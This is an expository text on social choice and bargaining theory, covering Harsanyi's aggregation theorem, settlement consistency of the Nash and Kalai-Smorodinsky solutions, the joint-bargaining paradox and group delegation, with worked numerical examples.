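Amartya Sen's deeper objection was that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being at all. They describe people's choices between lotteries, which depend partly on their attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann's well-being would be 0, 25 or 100 under three outcomes, but she is cautious and values the middle one the same as a coin toss between the other two. On a scale from 0 to 1, her utility for the middle outcome is then 0.5, although it gives her only a quarter of the well-being of the best one. Adding up such utilities therefore doesn't give total well-being. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount, Sen concluded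 that Harsanyi's first theorem was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense", and economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his critique without examining it further.

Mongin proves a version of the theorem for rules that must work for many different utility functions, and argues that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Dhillon, like Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, accepts a more modest reading in which the results describe the form a rule must take without justifying utilitarianism. That reading is enough for the question of splitting and merging groups, because a weighted sum is equally stable whether it adds up happiness or attitudes to risk.

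### Exaggeration

People can also gain by misreporting their utilities. Suppose Ann and Dan both have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 for x, y and z, and Ben has 0, 1 and 0.6. The honest totals are 2, 1 and 1.8, so x wins, which is Ben's worst option. If Ben claims a utility of 0.9 for z, its total rises to 2.1 and z wins. Restricting utilities to between 0 and 1 limits how much Ben can exaggerate, but it doesn't remove his incentive to do so.

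A group's delegate can also exaggerate. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben's delegate should report that z is ahead by 0.2. The delegate could instead pretend that both members care only about z, which would put z ahead by 2, the same lead that rescaling the pair's verdict produced. Rescaling groups therefore gives every group the influence it would have if its delegate exaggerated as much as the limits allow.

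Checking each delegate's total against the members' own reports would prevent delegates from overstating their group's strength, though members could still exaggerate individually. It would also require groups to disclose more than a final verdict. Keeping the rescaling would remove the delegates' incentive to overstate, but only by giving every group the maximum strength anyway.

### When groups hold different beliefs

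So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities. If people disagree about them, even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) describes two researchers, Jeremy and John, who must decide whether to work in a laboratory or a café before they know the weather. Suppose they have these utilities.

| | Laboratory, sun | Café, sun | Laboratory, rain | Café, rain |
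|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| John | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The laboratory has the higher total utility in either weather. But suppose Jeremy thinks there is a 90% chance of rain and John thinks there is a 90% chance of sun. Each then expects a utility of 0.81 from the café and 0.1 from the laboratory, so both prefer the café. Under any shared forecast, at least one of them would prefer the laboratory.

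Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos require that an option chosen in both kinds of weather also be chosen beforehand. If everyone assigns the same probabilities, the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with unanimity, anonymity and continuity is maximising total utility. If their probabilities can differ, no rule satisfies the requirement along with unanimity and anonymity. A similar conflict arises for Harsanyi's theorem. Brandl (2020) explains in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that Mongin proved in 1995 that if the group must have a single belief and a single utility function, the Pareto condition forces it to adopt one member's preferences, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same utilities.

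In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, such as bets on a fair coin. The group then no longer has to follow its members' agreement about the café, because that agreement comes from two opposite forecasts. Under this restricted condition, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its belief must be a weighted combination of their beliefs.

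Brandl derives the weights from six conditions. The most distinctive one applies when a person who was indifferent to everything acquires a preference. If the group was indifferent between two actions and agrees with that person about the probabilities of their outcomes, it must adopt the person's new preference between them. Together with anonymity, continuity and three other conditions, this requires averaging people's beliefs and adding their utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People who are indifferent to everything don't count towards the average belief. For Jeremy and John, the average forecast is a 50% chance of rain, and the laboratory wins by 1 to 0.9.

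Brandl's rule works in two stages if each group reports its average belief, the number of members who care about the outcome, and its unrescaled sum of utilities. Reporting only the group's preferences would lose the strength of its utilities, as before, but would usually preserve its average belief, because expected-utility preferences over uncertain actions reveal a single set of probabilities. If the members' utilities cancel out completely, however, the group would report indifference, and its members' beliefs would disappear from the overall average.

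Another stable procedure is to calculate each person's expected utilities from their own beliefs and then add the results. Here, the café wins by 1.62 to 0.2, however we group the people. This respects every unanimous preference, but the group no longer acts on a single belief. Stability doesn't show which procedure is better, but it does rule out mixing them, for example by averaging beliefs within groups and then adding the groups' expected utilities. With this mixture, Jeremy and John contribute 1 for the laboratory and 0.9 for the café if they form a group, but 0.2 and 1.62 if they remain separate.

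I find the case for averaging strongest when disagreement about facts drives the unanimity.

### Rules that almost respect unanimity

Real procedures may satisfy the Pareto condition only approximately. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, measures how far such a rule can be from a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. The converse also holds. When there are finitely many options, the distance to the closest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

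One of Nascimento's examples has three options and two people. The first person cares only about getting A and the second only about avoiding it, so both are indifferent between B and C. Suppose the decision maker's utilities are 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Preferring C to B violates Pareto indifference by 0.1. Multiplying the second person's utilities (0, 1 and 1) by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which are all within 0.05 of the decision maker's. But if the decision maker also assigned 0 to B, the violation would be as large as their entire utility scale, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

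The bound also limits how errors build up over two stages. If each group's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the second stage is within ε/2 of an average of the groups' utilities, the final result is within ε of a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. But rescaling can enlarge the errors. Ann and Ben's summed utilities span only 0.2, so stretching them to run from 0 to 1 turns an error of 0.05 into 0.25.

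Being close to some weighted sum doesn't guarantee that regrouping leaves the result unchanged. With weights of 10, 10 and 1, Ann, Ben and Cara's group satisfies the Pareto condition exactly, so ε is zero, yet it chooses z, whereas the direct count chose x.

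## Which bargaining solutions hold when some parties settle first?

The Nash solution satisfies settlement consistency, which means that when some parties take their agreed payoffs and leave, applying the solution again to the remaining parties gives them the same payoffs as before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, so one of the remaining parties can profit from reopening the deal.

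### Three ways to share the gains

Let S be the set of feasible payoffs and d the disagreement point. Each party can insist on its disagreement payoff, so only agreements with x ≥ d matter, and aᵢ is the most that party i could get from any of them. The Nash solution is

$$N(S,d)=\arg\max_{x\in S,\;x\ge d}\ \prod_i (x_i-d_i).$$

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts at d and moves in a straight line towards a, as far as S allows:

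$$K(S,d)=d+\lambda(a-d),\qquad \lambda=\max\{\lambda' : d+\lambda'(a-d)\in S\}.$$

The egalitarian solution also starts at d but gives every party the same gain:

$$E(S,d)=d+t\,(1,\dots,1),\qquad t=\max\{t' : d+t'(1,\dots,1)\in S\}.$$

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, compares the three solutions in a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The agreed tariff depends on which solution is used and on the parties' utilities.

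| Utility of the EU | Utility of the country | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − t | √t | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2(1 − t) | t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In the second row the country dislikes risk, and it gets a lower tariff under all three solutions. The third row differs from the first only in the unit of the EU's utility. This doesn't affect the first two solutions, but it does affect the egalitarian solution, which compares gains between parties.

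Bargaining solutions differ in which of several axioms they satisfy. Pareto optimality excludes an agreement if another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Scale invariance means that changing the unit of a party's utility must not change the underlying agreement. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing feasible agreements must not change the outcome as long as the chosen agreement remains feasible. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows in its favour and the others' possibilities among themselves stay the same.

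| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | With two parties | Not always |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Settlement consistency | Yes | No | Not always |

The Nash solution violates monotonicity in the following example. Ann and Ben can get 0.75 each, or one can get 1 and the other nothing, and lotteries over these agreements are allowed. The Nash solution gives them 0.75 each. Then a new agreement becomes available that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.7. For any payoff to Ann above zero, the most Ben can get is now higher than before. But the Nash solution moves to the new agreement, so Ben's payoff drops to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each of them about 0.77.

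Nash proved in 1950 that his solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and symmetry, a weaker form of anonymity. For two parties, scale invariance lets us rescale the utilities so that d is (0, 0) and the Nash agreement is (1, 1). The feasible set then lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. We can replace the set with the whole triangle under that line. The triangle is symmetric between the parties, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality the outcome is (1, 1). Going back to the original set only removes other agreements, so by independence the outcome is still (1, 1).

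That last step is controversial. Suppose two parties divide 1 equally, and a new restriction then caps the second party's share at 1/2. Independence requires the division to stay equal, although the second party now gets its maximum and the first gets only half of its own. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to this in 1957, and Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself had expressed misgivings about the axiom in 1953.

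### The carpenter who reopens the deal

Lensberg illustrates settlement consistency with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who ask an arbiter how to share the payment for building a house. The bricklayer finishes first, collects the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start unless given a larger share of what remains. The painter would be surprised if the arbiter now took the carpenter's side.

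An arbiter who uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can end up doing that. Suppose the payment is 1 and each person's utility equals the amount they receive, except that the carpenter's utility stops rising at 0.5. The highest possible utility is then 0.5 for the carpenter and 1 for each of the others, so the solution divides the payment in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2.

| | Carpenter | Painter | Bricklayer |
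|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, all three | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, after the bricklayer leaves | 0.27 | 0.33 | (0.4) |
| Nash, all three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nash, after the bricklayer leaves | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.33) |

Once the bricklayer has left with 0.4, the other two have 0.6 to divide. The painter can now get at most 0.6, but the carpenter can still get up to 0.5. The ratio of the carpenter's share to the painter's therefore changes from 1:2 to 5:6, which moves about 0.07 from the painter to the carpenter.

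The Nash solution can't change in this way. The agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains also maximises it among the agreements that leave the bricklayer's payoff at 0.33. The bricklayer's gain is the same in all of those agreements, so the Nash agreement also maximises the product of the other two gains among them.

The egalitarian solution also gives 0.33 each before and after one party settles. But its result can change when one party's limit holds back the rest. If three parties can get up to 1, 2 and 3 without taking anything from each other, equal gains mean 1 each, even though the second and third could get more at no one's expense. Once the first party leaves with 1, the same rule gives the other two 2 each.

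Leximin, a refinement that raises the lowest payoff first and then the next lowest, avoids this waste and gives the three parties 1, 2 and 3. If the first party leaves, the others still get 2 and 3.

### A theorem without the disputed axiom

Harsanyi used the two-party version of settlement consistency to extend a theory of two-party bargaining to larger groups. Under this condition, if the Nash solution gives the outcome of every two-party problem, and similar problems have similar outcomes, then it also gives the outcome of every larger problem.

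Lensberg's *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) starts with no assumption about how two parties bargain. It proves that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and settlement consistency. These axioms do not include independence of irrelevant alternatives, so someone who rejects that axiom can still have a reason to accept the Nash solution.

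The proof uses extra parties where Nash used a large triangle. For example, two parties might have a Nash agreement that gives them 1 each and a feasible set whose edge includes a straight line from (0.75, 1.25) to (1.25, 0.75). Beyond those points, the set may be lopsided. Three more parties then join them, and all five sit in a circle. In one arrangement, the first two face their original problem while the newcomers get 1 each. Rotating everyone's roles gives four more arrangements, and lotteries over all five are also feasible.

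All five parties are now in the same position, so anonymity requires equal payoffs, and Pareto optimality sets them at 1. When the three newcomers leave with their payoffs, the original pair is back in its original problem, because with five parties the lotteries add no new agreements for the pair. Settlement consistency therefore requires that the pair get 1 each, as under the Nash solution. If the straight part of the edge is shorter, the construction needs more parties. For edges with no straight part, Lensberg adds one more party and uses scale invariance.

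We can weaken Pareto optimality to the assumption that a party alone takes the highest payoff available. Suppose one party could get more than an agreement gives it without lowering anyone else's payoff. If everyone else left with their agreed payoffs, that party would take more, but settlement consistency requires its payoff to stay the same.

### When the supply of parties is limited

This proof can require any number of parties, and the theorem fails if the population is finite. Lensberg gives a counterexample with only three possible parties. They can have payoffs of (1, 1, 1) or (1.5, 1.5, 0), or choose between the two by tossing a coin with any odds. The Nash solution is (1, 1, 1). Another rule could choose the even coin toss, worth (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), in this problem and in relabelled or rescaled versions of it, and follow the Nash solution everywhere else.

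That rule satisfies all four axioms. If the third party leaves with 0.5, the other two can each get up to 1.25 without hurting each other, so they do. If the first party leaves with 1.25, any agreement that gives the second party more than 1.25 reduces the third's gain too much to raise the product of their gains. The remaining parties' payoffs stay the same whoever leaves, even though the rule gives the third party only half of its Nash payoff.

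In the same example, checking a proposed deal pair by pair is not enough to identify the Nash solution. Every coin toss between the two agreements passes the test for all three pairs, but only (1, 1, 1) is the Nash solution. This can happen because the feasible set has sharp corners. When its edge is smooth and all parties can trade gains with each other, a deal that passes every pairwise test is the Nash solution.

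Continuity, the requirement that similar problems have similar outcomes, excludes the artificial rule. Rounding the corners slightly would make that rule jump back to the Nash solution, near (1, 1, 1). With continuity added, Lensberg's theorem holds for any population of at least three potential parties, and settlement consistency is needed only for pairs. *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* (Thomson, 2020) shows that a weaker form of continuity, chosen to fit better with settlement consistency, is enough. The theorem fails with only two potential parties, because settlement consistency then restricts almost nothing and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also satisfies it.

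### One function for each party

Scale invariance does much of the work in singling out the Nash solution. In a second theorem, published in 1987, Lensberg drops both scale invariance and anonymity. A solution satisfies Pareto optimality, continuity and settlement consistency for pairs exactly when it has the form

$$F(S)=\arg\max_{x\in S}\ \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

with disagreement payoffs at zero. Each party has its own increasing function fᵢ, which stays the same whoever else is bargaining, and the functions must have a shape that guarantees a single maximum. The Nash solution belongs to this family because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

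Scoring rules in voting have a similar structure, since each ballot adds points to an option's total much as each party adds fᵢ(xᵢ) to an agreement's total. Once a party has settled, its term is the same for every agreement still open to the others, so it doesn't affect how those agreements compare. In both settings, the rule must add up separate contributions to satisfy a condition about changing groups.

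The proof is different, though, and resembles the argument about exchange rates between people's utilities. At the chosen agreement, the edge of the feasible set shows the rate at which the rule trades one party's payoff for another's. Under the Nash solution, if one party has 2 and another has 6, a small gain for the first counts as much as a gain three times as large for the second. Settlement consistency implies that this rate depends only on the two parties' payoffs, because all other parties could leave without changing the outcome. The rate between the first and second parties must equal the rate between the first and third multiplied by the rate between the third and second. If we hold the third party's payoff fixed, the rate therefore splits into two factors, one that depends only on the first party's payoff and one that depends only on the second's. Adding up these factors along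 each party's payoff scale gives the functions fᵢ.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not maximize any such sum. Without the carpenter's limit, it would divide the payment into three equal parts. With the limit, equal division is still feasible, but the solution is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which was also feasible without it. No fixed ranking of agreements can produce both choices, because it would have to put each division above the other.

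If all parties have the same function f, and doubling every feasible payoff doubles the outcome, then f must be a logarithm or a power function. These functions differ in how much weight they give the worse-off party. For instance, suppose two people divide a sum of money, and each dollar gives the first person 2 units of utility and the second 1.

| What the rule maximises | First person's share of the money |
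|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 100% |
| Sum of their square roots | 67% |
| Sum of their logarithms (Nash) | 50% |
| Sum of −1/utility | 41% |
| Lowest utility | 33% |

The three rules in the middle all satisfy settlement consistency. The first and last are limits of the family and can leave ties. Only the logarithm gives a solution that doesn't depend on the units of utility, so adding scale invariance leaves only the Nash solution or its weighted form. Anonymity then requires equal weights.

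Replacing scale invariance with individual monotonicity leads to leximin, at the opposite end of the family. Lensberg proves that leximin is the only solution that satisfies individual monotonicity, Pareto optimality, anonymity and settlement consistency. But leximin isn't continuous. If one party can get 2 and the other 1 without either reducing the other's payoff, leximin gives them 2 and 1. If the first party's extra unit lowers the second's payoff by even 0.01, leximin gives them 1 each. Anyone who uses it therefore has to measure payoffs very accurately.

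### Bargaining two at a time

So far, settlement consistency has tested an agreement that everyone reached together. The parties could also negotiate in pairs from the start. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003) studies n players who bargain in n − 1 two-player sessions. In each session the players take turns making offers, and delay reduces the value of any payoff. When they agree, one leaves with a share and the other goes on to the next session. The game has only one equilibrium in which every player's strategy is also optimal at each later stage. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the equilibrium outcome approaches the Nash solution under either of two rules for who leaves.

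To see why, suppose three very patient players divide a total of 1, and whoever accepts an offer leaves. In the last session, the remaining two split the rest equally. A player offered x in the first session could instead refuse, make the next offer and stay, and get (1 − x)/2. The offer must match that, so x = (1 − x)/2, which gives x = 1/3. The other two then split the remaining 2/3.

The result depends on this exchange of roles. If the same player always had to leave first, they could demand more, because the player who stays must share any further gain with the third player. So the order of settlement can matter in a real negotiation even if the final rule satisfies settlement consistency.

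### Is settlement consistency about fairness?

The carpenter's case looks unfair because one person gains from a departure while another loses. Thomson bases settlement consistency on solidarity, which requires that neither the carpenter nor the painter gain from the bricklayer's departure while the other loses. They can't both gain, because the original agreement was efficient. They can't both lose either, because their old payoffs are still available and the new agreement must also be efficient, so their payoffs stay the same.

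Settlement consistency is therefore fair only in how it treats a change, and the agreement itself can be as lopsided as we like. For example, a rule could maximise the carpenter's share first, then the painter's, then the bricklayer's, which gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the carpenter leaves, the painter still gets 0.5 and the bricklayer still gets nothing. In Lensberg's theorem, the anonymity condition excludes such favouritism.

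Other authors had described settlement consistency as an operational principle rather than a principle of fairness. Thomson disputes their versions of this view but finds one sense in which it is defensible. Lensberg's sum has a clear practical advantage for public bodies, because each body can calculate the part that concerns its own clients without information about other bodies' clients.

In *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, Driesen (2016) questions whether the agreement should always survive a departure. If people bargain according to what they can hope for, the bricklayer's departure weakens the painter, whose highest possible payoff falls from 1 to 0.6 while the carpenter's stays at 0.5. Driesen therefore requires consistency between two parties only when their highest possible payoffs shrink in the same proportion. The Kalai-Smorodinsky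 solution meets this condition. For example, if the carpenter leaves first with 0.2, the others' highest possible payoffs both fall from 1 to 0.8, and they still get 0.4 each.

This is a reasonable account of how people haggle, and Driesen doesn't present it as a general case against settlement consistency. It is less convincing as advice to an arbiter, because if the carpenter and the painter both foresee the second round, the carpenter has a reason to let the bricklayer settle first and then reopen the deal, and the painter has a reason not to sign.

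### Leaving is different from merging

All of these results assume that any agreement needs everyone's consent and that no subgroup can gain by leaving together. In larger groups, subgroups often do have outside options worth taking. Ray and Vohra (2025) extend the Nash solution to bargaining in which coalitions as well as individuals can leave the negotiation.

Settlement consistency also does not restrict what happens when parties merge. Under the Nash solution, the painter and bricklayer get 2/3 of the payment between them, and neither gains or loses if the other settles first. If the two merge and bargain with the carpenter as one party whose utility is their joint share, the solution maximises a product of two gains rather than three, and they get only 1/2.

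## Does a group lose by bargaining as one party?

Under the Nash solution, people who merge into one party get less than they would separately, unless the merged party is weighted by its number of members. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must all agree on how to divide 1 unit of money, and each person's utility is the amount they receive. Separately, they get 1/3 each. If Ann and Ben merge, Cara gets 1/2, which leaves Ann and Ben with 1/4 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same amounts as the Nash solution, both before and after the merger.

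Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. It arises in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent. Each person has a veto, so when Ann and Ben merge, they have one veto instead of two. Suppose an employer and 100 workers could produce a surplus only if all 101 agreed. The Nash solution would give the employer 1/101 of the surplus, and a union would raise the employer's share to 1/2. Real workers form unions to get more from an employer, but they rarely have such vetoes, because the employer can usually replace a worker who refuses.

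### One voice for each group

Chae and Heidhues (2004) extend the Nash solution to people who are already divided into groups. If person i belongs to a group of cᵢ members, the solution raises that person's gain to the power 1/cᵢ:

$$\delta(S,d)=\arg\max_{x\in S,\;x\ge d}\ \prod_i (x_i-d_i)^{1/c_i}.$$

The exponents in each group add up to 1, so every group has the same total weight, whatever its size. If all members of a group gain the same amount g, their factors multiply to g, which is what a single person bargaining alone would contribute with that gain.

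When p groups divide 1 unit of money, each member of a group of c people gets 1/(pc). Ann and Ben each get 1/4, because p and c are both 2. If all n people bargained separately, each would get 1/n. A group's members do worse than under separate bargaining exactly when their group is larger than the average size, n/p, so nobody loses if everyone pairs up.

*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) shows that this solution is the only one that satisfies three axioms. Two come from Nash: independence of irrelevant alternatives, and invariance to changes in the zero and unit of each person's utility. The third applies only to the division of 1 unit, and requires every group to get the same share and divide it equally among its members.

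The proof follows Nash's, except that we rescale utilities so that the solution gives each person 1/(pcᵢ). We then enlarge the feasible set and use the third axiom, instead of symmetry, to select that point.

Chae and Heidhues's own characterisation uses an axiom about delegation. If the members of a group are interchangeable, one of them can bargain for the whole group, and every member receives the payoff the representative gets. The axiom requires this payoff to be the same as when all the members take part.

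Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five solutions from more general theories of coalitions agree with this solution on bargaining problems. The outcome of a bargaining game in which members first agree on a proposal within their group, and the groups then vote on one another's proposals, also agrees with it. Zhang (2009), in *A note on the group bargaining solution*, traces a similar solution back to 1995. The paradox is therefore a common result of treating each group as one party, and isn't specific to one formula.

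In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues consider the paradox less relevant when people cannot choose their groups. Their example is a negotiation over greenhouse gases in which each country is a coalition of local governments. Nobody in that negotiation is deciding whether to merge, but the citizens of a large country may still object to having the same total weight as those of a small one.

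### Counting the members

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a whole family of solutions by a consistency axiom and several invariance and monotonicity conditions. In each solution, the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, for some constant α of at least zero. If the groups divide 1 unit of money, group k gets

$$\frac{c_k^{\alpha}}{c_1^{\alpha}+\dots+c_p^{\alpha}}.$$

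Ann and Ben's group has 2 members and Cara is alone, so their shares depend on α as follows.

| α | Ann and Ben together | Ann and Ben each | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With α = 0, a group's power doesn't depend on its size, and the paradox appears in full. With α = 1, a group's power is proportional to its size, and everyone gets what they would have got by bargaining in one step. Penrose's square-root weights correspond to α = 1/2 and remove only part of the loss.

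The only neutral value is α = 1. Two groups of a and b members have a combined power of a^α + b^α before they merge and (a + b)^α afterward. These are equal when α = 1. The merged group is weaker than the two separate groups combined when α is smaller, and stronger when α is larger. A value above 1 therefore replaces the paradox with the opposite problem. The pair in the last row gains at Cara's expense, and every group has a reason to absorb others.

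### When delegation changes nothing

Weighting groups by size is enough when people divide money and value it in the same way. In general, the result also depends on what each delegate tries to achieve. Suppose the delegate of group k judges every possible agreement x by the geometric mean of the members' gains:

$$U_k(x)=\Big(\prod_{i\in G_k}(x_i-d_i)\Big)^{1/c_k},$$

where G_k is the set of members. If the delegates then use the weighted Nash solution, with each group's size as its weight, they maximise

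$$\prod_k U_k(x)^{c_k}=\prod_k\ \prod_{i\in G_k}(x_i-d_i)=\prod_i (x_i-d_i).$$

This is the product that the one-step Nash solution maximises. The delegates therefore reach the same agreement as in one-step bargaining, however the people are grouped, as long as they can choose from all the original agreements. The same holds for groups of groups if each delegate is weighted by the number of people they represent. The members also have no reason to redivide their joint payoff afterwards, because the Nash solution satisfies settlement consistency.

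If each group instead counts once, as in Chae and Heidhues's solution, each member's exponent falls from 1 to 1/c. The outcome depends only on the members' final exponents. For instance, if delegates maximise the plain product of their members' gains, each delegate can count once and every member's exponent is still 1.

Neutral delegation therefore has four requirements: the geometric mean, weights by group size, the members' original disagreement points, and delegates who make no commitments that rule out some agreements in advance. In the table, Ann, Ben and Cara divide 12 units of money, and Ann and Ben share a delegate. Each row breaks one requirement and keeps the others. Amounts are in the order Ann, Ben, Cara.

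| Special feature of the case | What the delegate does | One step | With the delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counts as one person | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Ann gets 2 units of utility from each unit of money | Adds the members' utilities | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 0, 4 |
| Ann gets 3 if talks fail | Treats Ann's disagreement payoff as 0 | 6, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Ben has no use for more than 3 | Commits to an equal split | 4.5, 3, 4.5 | 3, 3, 6 |

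In the second row, the pair still gets 8 units, but the delegate gives them all to Ann, who gains twice as much utility as Ben from the same amount of money. The scale of Ann's utility is arbitrary, so Ben's loss has no basis in anyone's preferences.

In the third row, Ann loses 2 units, half of which go to Cara. A milder mistake would be for Ann and Ben to pool their disagreement payoffs by agreeing to share the 3 units equally if the talks fail. Each would then have a disagreement payoff of 1.5, and the outcome would be 4.5 for Ann, 4.5 for Ben and 3 for Cara. Cara would be unaffected, but Ann would lose 1.5 units to Ben.

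The last row shows how a promise inside the group can benefit an outsider. Once the pair has 6 units, Ben has 3, which is all he can use, and under the equal split half of every further unit is wasted. The delegate therefore has less to gain from pushing for more, and settles for 6. A delegate who could have given Ben 3 and the rest to Ann would have got 7.5 for the pair.

### A delegate who adds up utilities

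Adding up members' utilities can also change what the outsider gets. Suppose a conservation charity and five villages divide five plots of land, one beside each village, and nobody may use any of the land without an agreement. Each village cares only about how much of its own plot it can farm. The charity values the first plot at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 5. The charity has two-thirds of the bargaining power, and the villages have the other third.

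If one delegate represents the villages and adds up their utilities, the Nash solution maximises A²L, where A is the charity's utility and L is the total area farmed, measured in plots. The charity takes the three most valuable plots, so A = 12 and L = 2. If it also took 1% of the second plot, its utility would rise by 0.02, or 0.17%, which counts twice because A is squared. The villages' total would fall by 0.01, or 0.5%, so A²L would fall. If the charity instead gave up 1% of the third plot, the two effects would cancel almost exactly, and giving up more would lower A²L.

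If the five villages bargain separately, each has one-fifth of their third, or 1/15 of the total power. The solution then maximises

$$A^{10}\,y_1y_2y_3y_4y_5,$$

where yᵢ is the share of plot i that its village keeps. At the maximum, yᵢ = A/(10i). The land that each village keeps is therefore worth A/10 to the charity, or A/2 for all five. All the land is worth 15 to the charity, so A + A/2 = 15 and A = 10. Village i keeps 1/i of its plot.

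| | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 | Plot 5 | Charity's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages' shares, one delegate who adds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Villages' shares, bargaining separately | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 10 |

The villages have the same total power in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from adding their shares together. The delegate would trade all of one village's land for a little more of another's, which benefits the charity. A delegate who maximised the geometric mean of the five shares would reproduce the second row exactly.

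The same calculation applies to one person who is torn between a cause and leisure. The person may face any of five situations, which differ in how much help the cause needs. If the wish for leisure is treated as one party whose goal is the total free time across situations, the person has no leisure in three of them. If the wish for leisure in each situation is a separate party, the person has some leisure in all five.

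A delegate could add the villages' utilities with better weights. If village i's utility counts i times, the villages' total is 15 − A, and A²(15 − A) is largest at A = 10. The charity then gets the right amount, but many divisions of the land among the villages give the same total. The weights are also the reciprocals of the shares in the one-step solution, so someone would have to solve the original problem before instructing the delegate.

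No fixed set of weights works for every problem. Peitler and Schlag prove that no ranking of lotteries by expected utility always reproduces the choices of either the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a result they describe as well known. Suppose one alternative gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both solutions choose a coin toss between the alternatives, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, over either alternative alone. But a ranking by expected utility places the coin toss halfway between the two alternatives, so it can't rank above both.

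The delegate who uses the geometric mean does prefer the coin toss, since its value is 0.5 and each alternative's is 0. This delegate calculates each member's expected gain, then takes the geometric mean of those gains. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome first and then averaging would give the coin toss a value of 0 too, because someone gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

Delegation therefore cannot be neutral in every problem if the delegate has expected-utility preferences. Peitler and Schlag think an arbitrator should have such preferences, and they propose adding up utilities rescaled so that each person's disagreement payoff is 0 and the most they could get is 1. In the land example, the villages' utilities already have this scale, and a delegate who follows the proposal would leave three of the five villages with nothing. An arbitrator responsible for everyone might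 defend that result by pointing to the charity's gain, but a delegate for the villages could not.

### Keeping the right to make proposals

Another reply to the paradox changes the negotiation instead of the delegate's aims. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, takes up Chae and Heidhues's explanation that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders. Vidal-Puga treats this right as the right to make a proposal and builds a game in which merging doesn't reduce that right.

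In each round of the game, a randomly chosen member of each group proposes an agreement to the rest of the group. If all the groups accept their own members' proposals, the game selects one proposal and puts it to the other groups. After a refusal, the players usually try again, but there is some chance that the proposer drops out first. If the refusal came from another group, the whole proposing group may drop out instead. In an earlier version, each group's proposal had the same chance of selection. Vidal-Puga makes the chance proportional to the group's size, so each person is equally likely to have their proposal put to the other groups.

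When three people divide 1 unit and no smaller group can get anything, the equilibrium formula gives each of them 1/3, regardless of who has merged. Vidal-Puga also applies the game to an example by Stefan Krasa, Akram Temimi and Nicholas Yannelis, in which smaller groups can produce something on their own. The first two people can produce 1 each alone or 2 together, and all three can produce about 5.19.

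| | First two people, each | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1.135 | 2.917 |
| First two merged, one chance per group | 1.125 | 2.938 |
| First two merged, chances by group size | 1.167 | 2.854 |

By merging, the first two people each lose about 0.01 if every group has the same chance, but each gain about 0.03 if they keep their individual chances.

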